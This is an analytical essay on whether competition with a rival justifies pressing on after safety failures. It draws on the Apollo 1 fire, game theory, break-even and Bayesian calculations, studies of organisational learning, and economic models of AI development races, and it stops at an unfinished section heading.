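# Does Racing a Rival Justify Continuing Development After Safety Failures?

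## What does the rival argument claim?

The rival argument claims that a developer may, or even should, continue after a safety failure because a competitor will not stop and would otherwise reach the goal first. Developers often make this argument when an accident or a failed test shows that a hazardous technology is more dangerous than they had assumed, although the natural response is to stop until someone has found out why. The argument appears in the history of spaceflight and of weapons, and more recently in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI).

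NASA, the US space agency, faced this choice in early 1967, when it was trying to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. On 27 January, a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. Within a week, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the programme, NASA had stopped crewed tests in high-oxygen atmospheres and postponed crewed flights indefinitely, but let three uncrewed launches go ahead on schedule. It kept its goal of landing before 1970, and on 7 February its officials told a Senate committee that charges of risking lives to beat the Soviets to the Moon were "completely unfounded".

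So NASA neither simply stopped nor simply carried on, and it did not need a rival to want to continue. NASA's *55 Years Ago* quotes James Webb, the agency's head, as saying that the accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program". Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that Grissom had told an interviewer some weeks before his death that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. That reason would hold just as well if the Soviet Union had owned no rockets, whereas the rival argument makes the case for continuing depend on a competitor.

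### The six premises

A safety failure is an accident, a failed test or a near miss that shows a system to be more dangerous, or less under control, than its developers assumed. The Apollo fire fits this definition. The Senate report excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* describes the test conditions as "extremely hazardous" and says that neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised this. The rocket held no fuel, so nobody had thought the rehearsal risky. A near miss does little harm but would have done great harm with worse luck, as when a faulty thruster set the Gemini VIII spacecraft spinning wildly and forced its crew home early.

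Pressing on means continuing at the planned pace before anyone has understood and fixed the cause of the failure. Pausing means stopping the hazardous activity until a stated condition is met, though other work may continue. By that definition NASA paused, even though it continued uncrewed launches. Pacing is milder than pausing because the developer doesn't stop altogether but advances no faster than safety work can keep up.

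Set out in full, the rival argument has six premises.

1. A rival is pursuing the same thing.
2. The rival is close enough for a pause to matter.
3. The rival's arriving first would be much worse than the developer's arriving first.
4. The rival would not pause too.
5. Continuing does not itself bring a disaster comparable to losing.
6. No milder course would do, such as a pause in the dangerous part of the work alone, or an agreement with the rival.

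Later sections test these premises, which people seldom state in full. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz divides the case for an American race against China to build a dominating AI into four theses: that such an AI is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build it soon enough, and that racing remains its best option even if other countries react badly. Debate usually focuses on the last thesis and assumes the others. Similarly, after a safety failure, people argue that "they won't stop" (premise 4) and assume the other premises.

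Evidence that a rival exists can easily be mistaken for evidence that the rival is close. The Space Review's *Webb's Giant* relates that in July 1967, with Apollo under pressure in Congress, Webb told senators that the Soviets were preparing a booster larger than America's Saturn V. He was right about the rocket, and so about the existence of a rival, but that didn't establish how close the rival was. The *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* put the earliest possible Soviet landing in mid-to-late 1969 and the most likely date in 1970 or 1971, while NASA's schedule that May still had Americans landing in the last quarter of 1968. Premise 2 can fail because a developer is far enough ahead to pause without losing its lead, or because it is so far behind that it gains nothing by refusing to pause.

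Premise 4 is a forecast about another party's conduct, and the developer's own conduct can make it come true. Mateusz found no clear sign, as of early 2025, that China's leaders were seeking AI that would dominate the world, and he warned that an American crash programme might start the race it was supposed to answer. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a sharper form of the premise, raised by the blogger Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down works mostly on developers who care about safety, so the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. If that is right, a pause would let a less careful developer win.

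Premises 3 and 5 are in tension, because the more dangerous a technology would be in a rival's hands, the more dangerous one's own accidents with it would be. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Anyone who says that the United States must build ASI before China does is assuming that it would overpower any army on Earth. If so, losing control of it would also be catastrophic for everyone, including its builder.

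The word "comparable" in premise 5 still allows considerable danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. This government considers Chinese dominance no better than human extinction, so it accepts the 10% risk and builds. Its decision depends almost entirely on treating those two outcomes as equally bad, which is a value judgement that engineering cannot settle.

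NASA's response is a partial counterexample to premise 6, because the agency halted the work that could kill a crew and kept testing rockets. For cases where defenders of racing think no such middle way exists, *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* proposes that starting a race may make sense for someone who would win it now, provided that a nastier one is inevitable later. This argument depends heavily on the word "inevitable", which rules out agreement in advance.

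### Three questions that people run together

If all six premises hold, they strongly support the claim that continuing development serves the developer's own aims. They don't establish that continuing is morally permissible, because the risk may fall on people whose aims it doesn't serve. They also don't establish whether race pressure caused the safety failure.

Critics of Apollo mixed up two questions in 1967. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, they asked whether the end-of-decade deadline was making the programme unmanageable, and whether there was any real contest with the Soviets to justify the hurry. The first question is about what the deadline caused and the second is about whether it was justified, so a yes to one doesn't settle the other. Soviet competition might have helped cause the Apollo 1 fire and still have been a good reason to continue afterwards.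 Or the fire might have had nothing to do with the Soviets, and continuing might still have been reckless.

The three questions also call for different evidence. Prudence depends on what the developer could know at the time about the odds and the stakes. Permissibility depends partly on who consented. The astronauts knew and accepted the risks of spaceflight, which helps justify risking their own lives but does little to justify risking a bystander's. Showing that a race caused a failure requires an account of what would have happened without the rival. The board that investigated the fire concluded that the Apollo team, absorbed in the hard problems of space travel, had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Haste can produce that kind of oversight, but so can confidence, and American crews had by then flown sixteen orbital missions without serious mishap.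 Even proof of haste would not show that a race caused it, since schedule pressure can also come from a budget, a customer or a political promise.

### What kind of contest, and whose risk?

In a race, strictly speaking, arriving before a competitor is worth more than arriving after them. The prize is what the first to arrive gains over the second. The Moon landing was a race because only one country could have the prestige of being first. People may behave as if they were racing even when the prize is small or missing, a point that Grace (2026) says in *AI as a Trojan horse race* is hard to get across. The fact that AI companies are moving fast and calling it a race does not show that moving fast serves even their own interests.

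An arms build-up has no finishing line. Two nuclear powers that keep adding warheads care about how their forces compare from year to year, and a few months' delay may matter little if each can still retaliate. Their problem is the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer tend to make another less safe. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

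Market competition is another kind of race, with lower stakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. A firm that pauses in such a market may lose money, perhaps a lot. That loss matters, but it supports premise 3 much less than the fear of subjugation does. People who call all these cases "races" make the less urgent ones sound as urgent as the others.

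Who bears the danger matters just as much. A private hazard falls only on the developer who takes it. The Apollo fire killed Americans and left the Soviet programme untouched. Vladimir Komarov's death that April, on the first crewed flight of the Soviet Soyuz spacecraft, was the Soviet Union's loss. A shared hazard falls on both rivals and on outsiders, whoever causes it. During the Second World War, some physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, class loss of control over ASI as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and the rival.

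A shared hazard strengthens premise 3, because a careless rival can kill the developer as well as beat it. But the developer's own carelessness is just as deadly, and winning gives no protection from it, which weakens premise 5.

### Two games

The rival, treated so far as a fixed obstacle, has the same choice to make and may be using the same argument. Such reasoning can lead to what game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, calls a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own move. That outcome may not be good for anyone.

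The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. In the version below, each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the rival's. The numbers are only ranks, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival presses on |
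|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer presses on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival pauses, the developer gets 3 by pausing and 4 by pressing on. If the rival presses on, the developer gets 1 by pausing and 2 by pressing on. Pressing on is better either way, which makes it the dominant strategy. The rival's reasoning is identical, so both press on and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Trust does not solve this problem, because a developer who is certain that the rival will pause still does better by pressing on.

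The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each side prefers a joint pause to gaining a lead by continuing development while the other pauses.

| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Developer presses on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

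Here the developer's best move is to match the rival. If the rival pauses, the developer gets a payoff of 4 by pausing and 3 by pressing on. If the rival presses on, the developer gets 2 by pressing on and 1 by pausing. There are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both press on. Each side would pause if it were sure the other would, but presses on because it isn't sure.

Premise 4 therefore matters only in the stag hunt, where the whole argument depends on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would continue even if the rival stopped. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a halt to ASI consider racing the dominant strategy, even for states that admit it could end in catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman reply that ASI is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because the danger of building it undermines the advantage a state would gain by racing alone. Researchers use formal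 race models to work out when each game applies.

How much a state must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a value of 10 to each side for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected value if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

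## When is pressing on the better bet, and how does a failure change the odds?

Suppose a developer has just had a failure, and its rival will continue at the same pace whatever the developer does. Pressing on then makes the developer more likely to finish first than pausing would, but less likely to finish safely. A little algebra shows how bad the rival's victory would have to be for pressing on to be the better bet.

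### The break-even value

Give the developer's own safe victory a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. The rival's safe victory has a value, v, somewhere on that scale. It might be 0.9 if coming second would hardly matter, or close to 0 if it would be nearly as bad as the disaster itself. The developer arrives first with probability w. If it does, its victory ends in disaster with probability d. If the rival arrives first, the rival's victory ends in disaster with probability q. Either course of action is then worth

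w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − q)v

The part before the plus sign is the developer's chance of winning safely. The rest is the rival's chance of winning safely, multiplied by what that victory is worth to the developer.

Write w_P and d_P for the probabilities if the developer presses on, and w_S and d_S if it pauses (S as in stopping). The two courses are equally good when

w_P(1 − d_P) + (1 − w_P)(1 − q)v = w_S(1 − d_S) + (1 − w_S)(1 − q)v

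Collecting the terms in v on one side and dividing gives the break-even value, v*:

v* = ( w_P(1 − d_P) − w_S(1 − d_S) ) / ( (w_P − w_S)(1 − q) )

Provided that pressing on raises the chance of arriving first, it is the better bet only if v is below v*.

Suppose the developer has a 70% chance of winning the race if it presses on and a 50% chance if it pauses. Its win would end in disaster 20% of the time if it pressed on and 5% of the time if it paused, while a win by the rival would end in disaster 20% of the time either way. Pressing on then raises the chance that the developer wins safely from 47.5% to 56%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, but lowers the chance that the rival wins safely from 40% to 24%, a loss of 16 points. The break-even value v* is 0.085 / 0.16, or about 0.53, so the developer should press on if it values a safe win by the rival at less than about half as much as its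 own, and pause if it values it at more.

In a hundred such races, the developer wins 50 even if it pauses and loses 30 even if it presses on. The pause decides the winner in the remaining 20. Pausing prevents 7.5 disasters among the 50 races the developer would win anyway, while pressing on gives the developer 16 safe victories that would otherwise go to the rival. Whether that gain outweighs the 7.5 disasters depends on how much better the developer's victory is than the rival's, and it no longer does once v reaches 0.53.

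The table keeps the chances of arriving first at 70% and 50% and varies the dangers.

| Situation | d_P | d_S | q | v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Same, with a more reckless rival | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| After a failure, if a pause repairs the fault | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| After a failure, if some of the new danger would survive a pause | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

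The case for pressing on is much stronger when the rival is reckless. If the rival's chance of disaster were above about 57%, v* would exceed 1, and the developer should race even if the rival's safe victory would be just as good as its own.

A failure, by contrast, strengthens the case for pausing, but how much depends on what a pause could achieve. If the pause would repair the fault, pressing on makes sense only for someone who thinks the rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. If much of the new danger would remain after the pause, v* falls only from 0.53 to 0.41, and many people who favoured pressing on before the failure could reasonably still favour it.

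How much a pause lowers the developer's chance of arriving first matters as much. If the developer still had a 60% chance after pausing, instead of 50%, then even before the failure its chance of winning safely would be higher with a pause (57%) than without one (56%). Pausing would then be right even for the government that Katzke and Futerman imagine, which in effect sets v at 0. So the answer can depend on how close the rival is.

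All these figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. In the example, each percentage point added to d_P lowers v* by more than 0.04, and nobody can estimate the chance of disaster from a new technology to the nearest percentage point. The formula is therefore more useful for working out what a person must believe to press on than for deciding whether to do so.

### What the formula leaves out

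The most important omission is other people's interests. The values 1, v and 0 are the developer's own, and outsiders may share the danger but not the prize. A bystander who doesn't care which side wins would set v at 1. Since v* is below 1 in every row of the table, that bystander would want the developer to pause in all four situations, including the one with the reckless rival. The calculation should therefore include outsiders' losses as well as the developer's.

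The formula also assumes a shared hazard, because it gives the rival's disaster the same value, 0, as the developer's own. If the hazard is private, pausing is more attractive, because the rival's accident may do the developer little harm and may even give it another chance to win after losing its lead.

Delay has downsides besides the risk of losing the race. If the technology would cure diseases, a pause postpones the cures no matter who wins. The formula doesn't cover these downsides, or partial pauses like NASA's in 1967. A real rival may respond to a pause by pausing too or by speeding up, and analyzing those responses requires game theory.

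### How much should one failure change the estimate?

An accident gives developers reason to change their estimate of how dangerous their system is, even though the system is no more dangerous than it was before. They can calculate how much to change the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

Suppose the developers think a system fails in either 2% or 10% of trials and consider the two rates equally likely. Their expected failure rate is 6%. If 1,000 systems, half of each kind, each went through one trial, the 500 worse systems would produce about 50 failures and the 500 better ones about 10. So a system that fails its trial has a five in six chance of being the worse kind. Its expected failure rate rises to five-sixths of 10% plus one-sixth of 2%, or about 8.7%.

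One success would have lowered the estimate only from 6% to about 5.8%, because both kinds of system usually succeed. After a single failure, the developers would need 19 successes in a row to return to even odds. A developer who answers a failure by pointing to earlier successes may have a fair point, but only if the run of successes is long and comes from trials that could have exposed the same fault.

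The size of the revision depends on how unsure the developers were beforehand. If they had been 95% confident of the lower rate, one failure would move their estimate from 2.4% to about 3.7%. If the only possible rates had been 2% and 3%, the estimate would hardly move. Some failures also show that the developers were considering the wrong possibilities. The Apollo fire, for example, revealed a danger that was missing from the calculation, and Bayes' rule can't give the right answer when the true explanation isn't among the possibilities considered.

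A failure can also be evidence about the rival's system if the two systems share a cause of failure, such as the same component, the same physics or the same mistaken assumption. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners cast suspicion on lithium-ion batteries (Keller and Rady 2015, *Breakdowns*). Similarly, the version of the US rule *14 C.F.R. § 417.224* that applied until March 2026 required anyone estimating the failure probability of a rocket with fewer than two flights to take account of earlier launches of similarly developed vehicles.

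If the rival's system is certain to have the same failure rate as the developer's, the estimate for the rival should also rise from 6% to 8.7%. If there is only an even chance that the two rates are the same, and the failure is no evidence about the rival's system when they differ, the estimate should rise to about 7.3%.

In this example, bad news that applies equally to both sides weakens the overall case for pressing on. Someone who wants to press on could argue that the rival has also proved more dangerous than anyone thought, so beating it matters more. That argument has some merit, because raising the rival's chance of disaster from 20% to 30% in the last row of the table lifts v* from 0.41 to 0.46. But v* is still below the 0.53 from before the failure.

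### Learning from each other's breakdowns

Keller and Rady, two economists, studied what happens when several users of a new technology learn its failure rate together. Each user divides its effort between a risky machine and a safe machine with a known running cost. The risky machines are either all good or all bad. Good ones break down rarely enough to cost less than the safe machine, while bad ones break down often enough to cost more. Users can see each other's choices and breakdowns, so they all share the same estimate of the chance that the risky machines are bad. That estimate falls gradually while nothing breaks, and it falls faster when more risky machines are running. When any user's machine breaks down, the shared estimate jumps, by the same Bayesian arithmetic as in the example above.

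There is no prize in this model for being first, so it separates the effects of learning from the effects of racing.

In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that the risky machines are bad, and everyone switches to the safe one for good. Until then, each user has to decide how high a chance of a bad machine to accept. In Keller and Rady's numerical example, a bad machine breaks down once per unit of time on average, each breakdown costs 8, and the safe machine costs 2 per unit of time. A user who cared only about immediate costs would run the risky machine as long as the chance that it was bad was no more than 25%, because 25% of 8 is 2. With the discount rate from the same example, Keller and Rady's formulas give a limit of 40% for a lone user who looks ahead and 50% for two users who cooperate.

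The difference between 25% and 40% comes entirely from the option to stop later. At 40%, a user who had to keep the risky machine forever would expect to pay 3.2 per unit of time, against 2 for the safe one. Being able to switch after the first breakdown saves 1.2, which brings the expected payment down to 2.

A developer may start a dangerous project because it expects to stop if something goes wrong. If it answers every failure by saying that the rival won't stop, it no longer has that option. In this model, a developer that will never stop should start only if the chance of a bad machine is below 25%. A large enough prize could justify starting at a higher risk, but the developer would have to count the full danger of never stopping before it starts.

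When two users act independently, each is tempted to let the other take the risk of testing the machine. In the same illustration, the formulas imply that both run the risky machine at full effort only when the chance of its being bad is below a third. Above that they use it less, and they stop altogether at about 46%, compared with 40% for a lone user. Keller and Rady call this an encouragement effect, because a period without breakdowns makes the other user more willing to run the machine, which gives both more results to learn from. They suggest that such learning would lead aircraft makers to try a new battery sooner, apart from any wish to beat a competitor. An observer who saw two firms pushing ahead with a risky technology for this reason could easily mistake it for a race.

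If good machines also break down occasionally, users who were confident enough beforehand that theirs was good should carry on after one breakdown.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to dangerous technologies: a breakdown harms only the user whose machine failed, and everyone survives to learn from it. If one developer's accident could kill the other, a developer that considers only its own losses will take too much risk. And if an accident could kill everyone, nobody can plan on learning from the first one.

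Users in the model also see each other's breakdowns, whereas real rivals often hide them. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) cites Akcigit and Liu (2016), who study a contest in which a risky line of research can yield bad news and a competitor may conceal it. A rival can't repair a fault it hasn't heard about, so a developer facing a shared hazard has a selfish reason to publish what went wrong, even if doing so helps its competitor.

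### When is a pause worth its cost?

A pause has value only if it leads to repairs or to knowledge that could change what the developer does next.

If a pause fixes nothing, so that the danger afterward is the same as before (d_S = d_P), the break-even value reduces to (1 − d_P)/(1 − q). With a 30% chance of disaster for the developer and 20% for the rival, that is about 0.88, so pressing on would be the better bet unless the rival's victory were nearly as good as the developer's own. People who object that a pause would merely hand the lead to a competitor often assume, without saying so, that nobody would fix anything in the meantime.

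A pause can be worthwhile for what the developer learns, even if it repairs nothing. Suppose the developer's 30% chance of disaster is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 10% and 50%, and an investigation would reveal which is correct. Suppose also that the rival's safe victory is worth 0.8. Pressing on is worth about 0.68 and an idle pause 0.67, so the developer should press on. But a pause with an investigation is worth about 0.71, because the developer can continue if the danger is low and drop out of the race if it is high. If the rival's safe victory were worth only 0.6, the developer would continue whatever the investigation found, so the investigation would be worth nothing to it.

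That suggests asking of any proposed pause what result would lead the developer to stop for good or change the design. If no result would, only the repairs made during the pause can justify it.

The length of a useful pause depends on the fault. After a launch failure, according to Aerospace America, it depends on how long engineers need to isolate the cause, test the fix on the ground and prove it in flight. Space.com's *When will SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket return to flight* reports that two investigations into Falcon 9 problems took about two weeks. After Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket blew up in 2026, GeekWire quoted an estimate of three to six months for an accident confined to the rocket, but this one had also badly damaged the launch pad. A two-week pause may barely reduce a developer's chance of arriving first, while a six-month pause could lose it the race, so the length of a pause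 is one of the main factors in deciding whether to take it.

Some direct evidence suggests that slowing down after a failure helps. In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) analysed orbital launches from 1957 to 2017. Organisations generally learned more when they launched in quicker succession, but they learned better at a slower pace after a recent failure or when the work was new or complex. This supports pausing or slowing down after a failure, which is when the rival argument is used to justify speed. It also counts against slowing down as a general habit, since a developer that launches rarely gets little practice. However, the study compared how well organisations learned, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was worth the ground they lost to competitors.

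### Do organisations learn from their failures?

An optimist could reply that a developer learns from a failure and will be safer afterwards even if it presses on. The best-known evidence comes from an earlier study by the same two researchers, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), who examined more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts by 36 organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports 426 failures, while Winnipeg Agilist (2012), a blog that quotes the paper at length, reports 443. Either way, a little over 9% of the launches failed.

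Madsen and Desai used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Past failures were associated with a lower chance of another failure, while past successes had no statistically detectable effect. Organisations also learned from other organisations' failures, and they learned more from large failures than from small ones. The researchers estimated that after a year, an organisation retained 89% of the knowledge it had gained from failures but only 34% of the knowledge it had gained from successes.

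Madsen and Desai compared each organisation with its own earlier record. In the passages that Winnipeg Agilist reproduces, they say the finding does not mean that organisations that have failed are safer than those that have not. An organisation could improve a good deal after a failure and still be more dangerous than one that had never had an accident.

They also thought that organisations learn too little from near misses. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. Insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai advised studying small failures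 and near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. Experimenters have since studied why people find this so hard.

The main result may be partly a statistical illusion. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random series of 1,000 trials with a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. When they applied the usual method, which relates each outcome to the running totals of past successes and failures, most of the series showed statistically significant "learning from failure". Part of the reason is that every run of successes, except possibly the last, ends in a failure. Within each run, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, which makes past successes look harmful and past failures look helpful.

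Bennett and Snyder say Madsen and Desai's study used this method, though its controls may have reduced the problem. When they applied a method without the flaw to more than 111,000 American liver transplants, they found little sign of learning. If one patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same hospital was slightly more likely to die within a day too.

Other evidence from rocketry is also mixed. The Space Review found that new launch companies failed on 57% of their second launches and 33% of their third, but attributed the improvement as much to failed companies dropping out as to lessons learned. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate for orbital launches at more than 5%, with no significant improvement in fifty years. New rockets and new companies keep entering that average, so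 it could stay flat even while individual organisations improve.

Learning from rivals is no more certain. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* reports that biotechnology projects were more likely to fail when other firms had had more failures in related work. The firms may have ignored each other's mistakes, or they may all have been attempting something very difficult, in which case the earlier failures were a warning about a shared cause.

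A developer that presses on therefore can't count on having learned from its accident. In the formula, a pause lowers the danger, but that reduction has to come from work such as finding the cause and testing a repair.

### Money already spent

Developers also sometimes continue because they have already given up so much. Economists call it the sunk-cost error when someone lets an unrecoverable cost affect a decision about the future. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) found that theatre-goers who had paid more for their season tickets went to more plays over the next six months, and attributed this to a wish not to appear wasteful.

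Past spending cancels out of the break-even calculation. If a developer has spent ten billion dollars, that money is gone whether it presses on or pauses, so subtracting it from both sides leaves v* unchanged. The same applies, hard as it may sound, to lives already lost. "We have come too far to let them win now" can still contain a good argument, because a developer that has come far may be close to finishing, which affects its chance of arriving first. But the remaining distance is what matters, so two developers with the same distance to go should make the same choice even if one has spent ten times as much.

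Research by Craig McKenzie and a colleague, described by the business school IESE, suggests that people whose preferences are incomplete may have good reason to stand by an earlier decision, since doing so keeps their choices consistent. A manager may also persist to avoid blame for starting the project, which can be rational for the manager but bad for the organisation. After a safety failure, this fear of blame gives the people who approved the original schedule a personal reason to find the argument about racing a rival convincing.

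## What happens when both rivals reason this way?

The break-even calculation treats the rival's conduct as fixed, but a real rival can make the same calculation. Economists and political scientists have modelled races in which both sides choose how to act, mostly with AI in mind. The predicted outcomes range from full safety to certain disaster, largely because the models are based on different assumptions about how a disaster happens.

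### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work builds on the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner depends mostly on capability when μ is large and mostly on who takes fewer precautions when μ is small.

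A team's own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, as in the break-even formula. The rival's safe win, v in that formula, is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team values its rival's safe win no more than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. In equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning a race that it would have lost is worth s − s(1 − e), or es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which makes the expected loss ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when

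s = μ/(2e)

In the model, both teams take full precautions if μ/(2e) is at least 1, where μ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking and e is the enmity between the teams. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity from there restores full safety.

With n teams, the 2 in the formula becomes n. As n grows, each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but cutting corners slightly still helps it as much as before. Knowing who is ahead can also increase the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

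| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, which in a close race is not very cautious. So a failed test that shows a developer how far behind it is could lead it to take more risks.

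Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. When skill matters little and enmity is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of many teams is rarely weak.

### The laggard and the most reckless rival

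Teams in that model choose once, so they cannot wait for the technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait. They learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win immediately, but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would harm both states more than losing would. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival wins first.

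When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's current version is too weak to give it much of a chance, the laggard prefers to wait, so the danger is often greatest when the two states are level. But if enmity is high and its version might well work, the laggard deploys before the technology is safe, since waiting would probably mean losing. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

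Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses its most powerful version until it has mastered the technology. After a safety failure, a partial repair that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster if it persuaded both sides that the technology was safe enough to use.

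In both of these models, a developer's caution makes its own technology safer, but that may not help much if someone else's technology can kill everyone. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own version. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but if the loosest version crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, all of them suffer a catastrophe.

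Unless players randomise, they all choose the same restrictions in equilibrium. A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it relaxes them until the two match. The levels of restriction that can last then depend only on the player who values victory most, even if the others are much more cautious.

A careful developer who pauses alone falls behind and gains no safety, which is a strong point in favour of the rival argument. But the same reasoning applies to every player, so it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless. Even the safest equilibrium can be dangerous. In Polborn's numerical example, there are two players, and the keener one values victory at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a 10% stronger system gives a player 4 to 3 odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe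 is about 7%. If the odds are 17 to 1, it is about 42%.

Adding players helps here, contrary to the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With five players, the 42% falls to 32%, because loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as fatal.

### When does a rival stop?

None of these models shows what a developer does after seeing its rival stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may occur, at a rate called the hazard rate, and end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

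If a firm's rival has just stopped, the firm can raise all its future profits by some percentage by advancing a little longer, but it also risks losing all of them. It should therefore continue while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate, and stop once the gain has fallen to that rate. At a hazard rate of 12% a year, it continues if another year of work would raise profits by about 20%, and stops if the gain would be only 10%. The size of the firm's profits doesn't affect the decision, because a disaster would wipe them out whether they were large or small.

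If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where this rule would stop two firms that are level. At that point, each firm would stop if its rival did, so either can stop knowing that the other will follow. Each firm is better off if both stop than if both continue. Competition may still carry them further than a monopolist would go, but it doesn't produce an endless race. A failure that raises both firms' estimates of the hazard brings the stopping point closer.

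The conclusion changes if news travels slowly. A firm that stops first then falls behind for a while, and its rival's progress keeps the danger alive. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 25%, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 10%. With a constant hazard rate λ, higher than α, racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

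rα/(λ − α + β)

At a hazard rate of 100% a year, which gives the firms a 37% chance of surviving each year, this means an average delay of more than 15 years. At 60% a year, a delay of more than seven years is enough. Slower news is tolerable when the technology is more dangerous, because an endless race is worth less to the firms.

### Trusting the rival to follow

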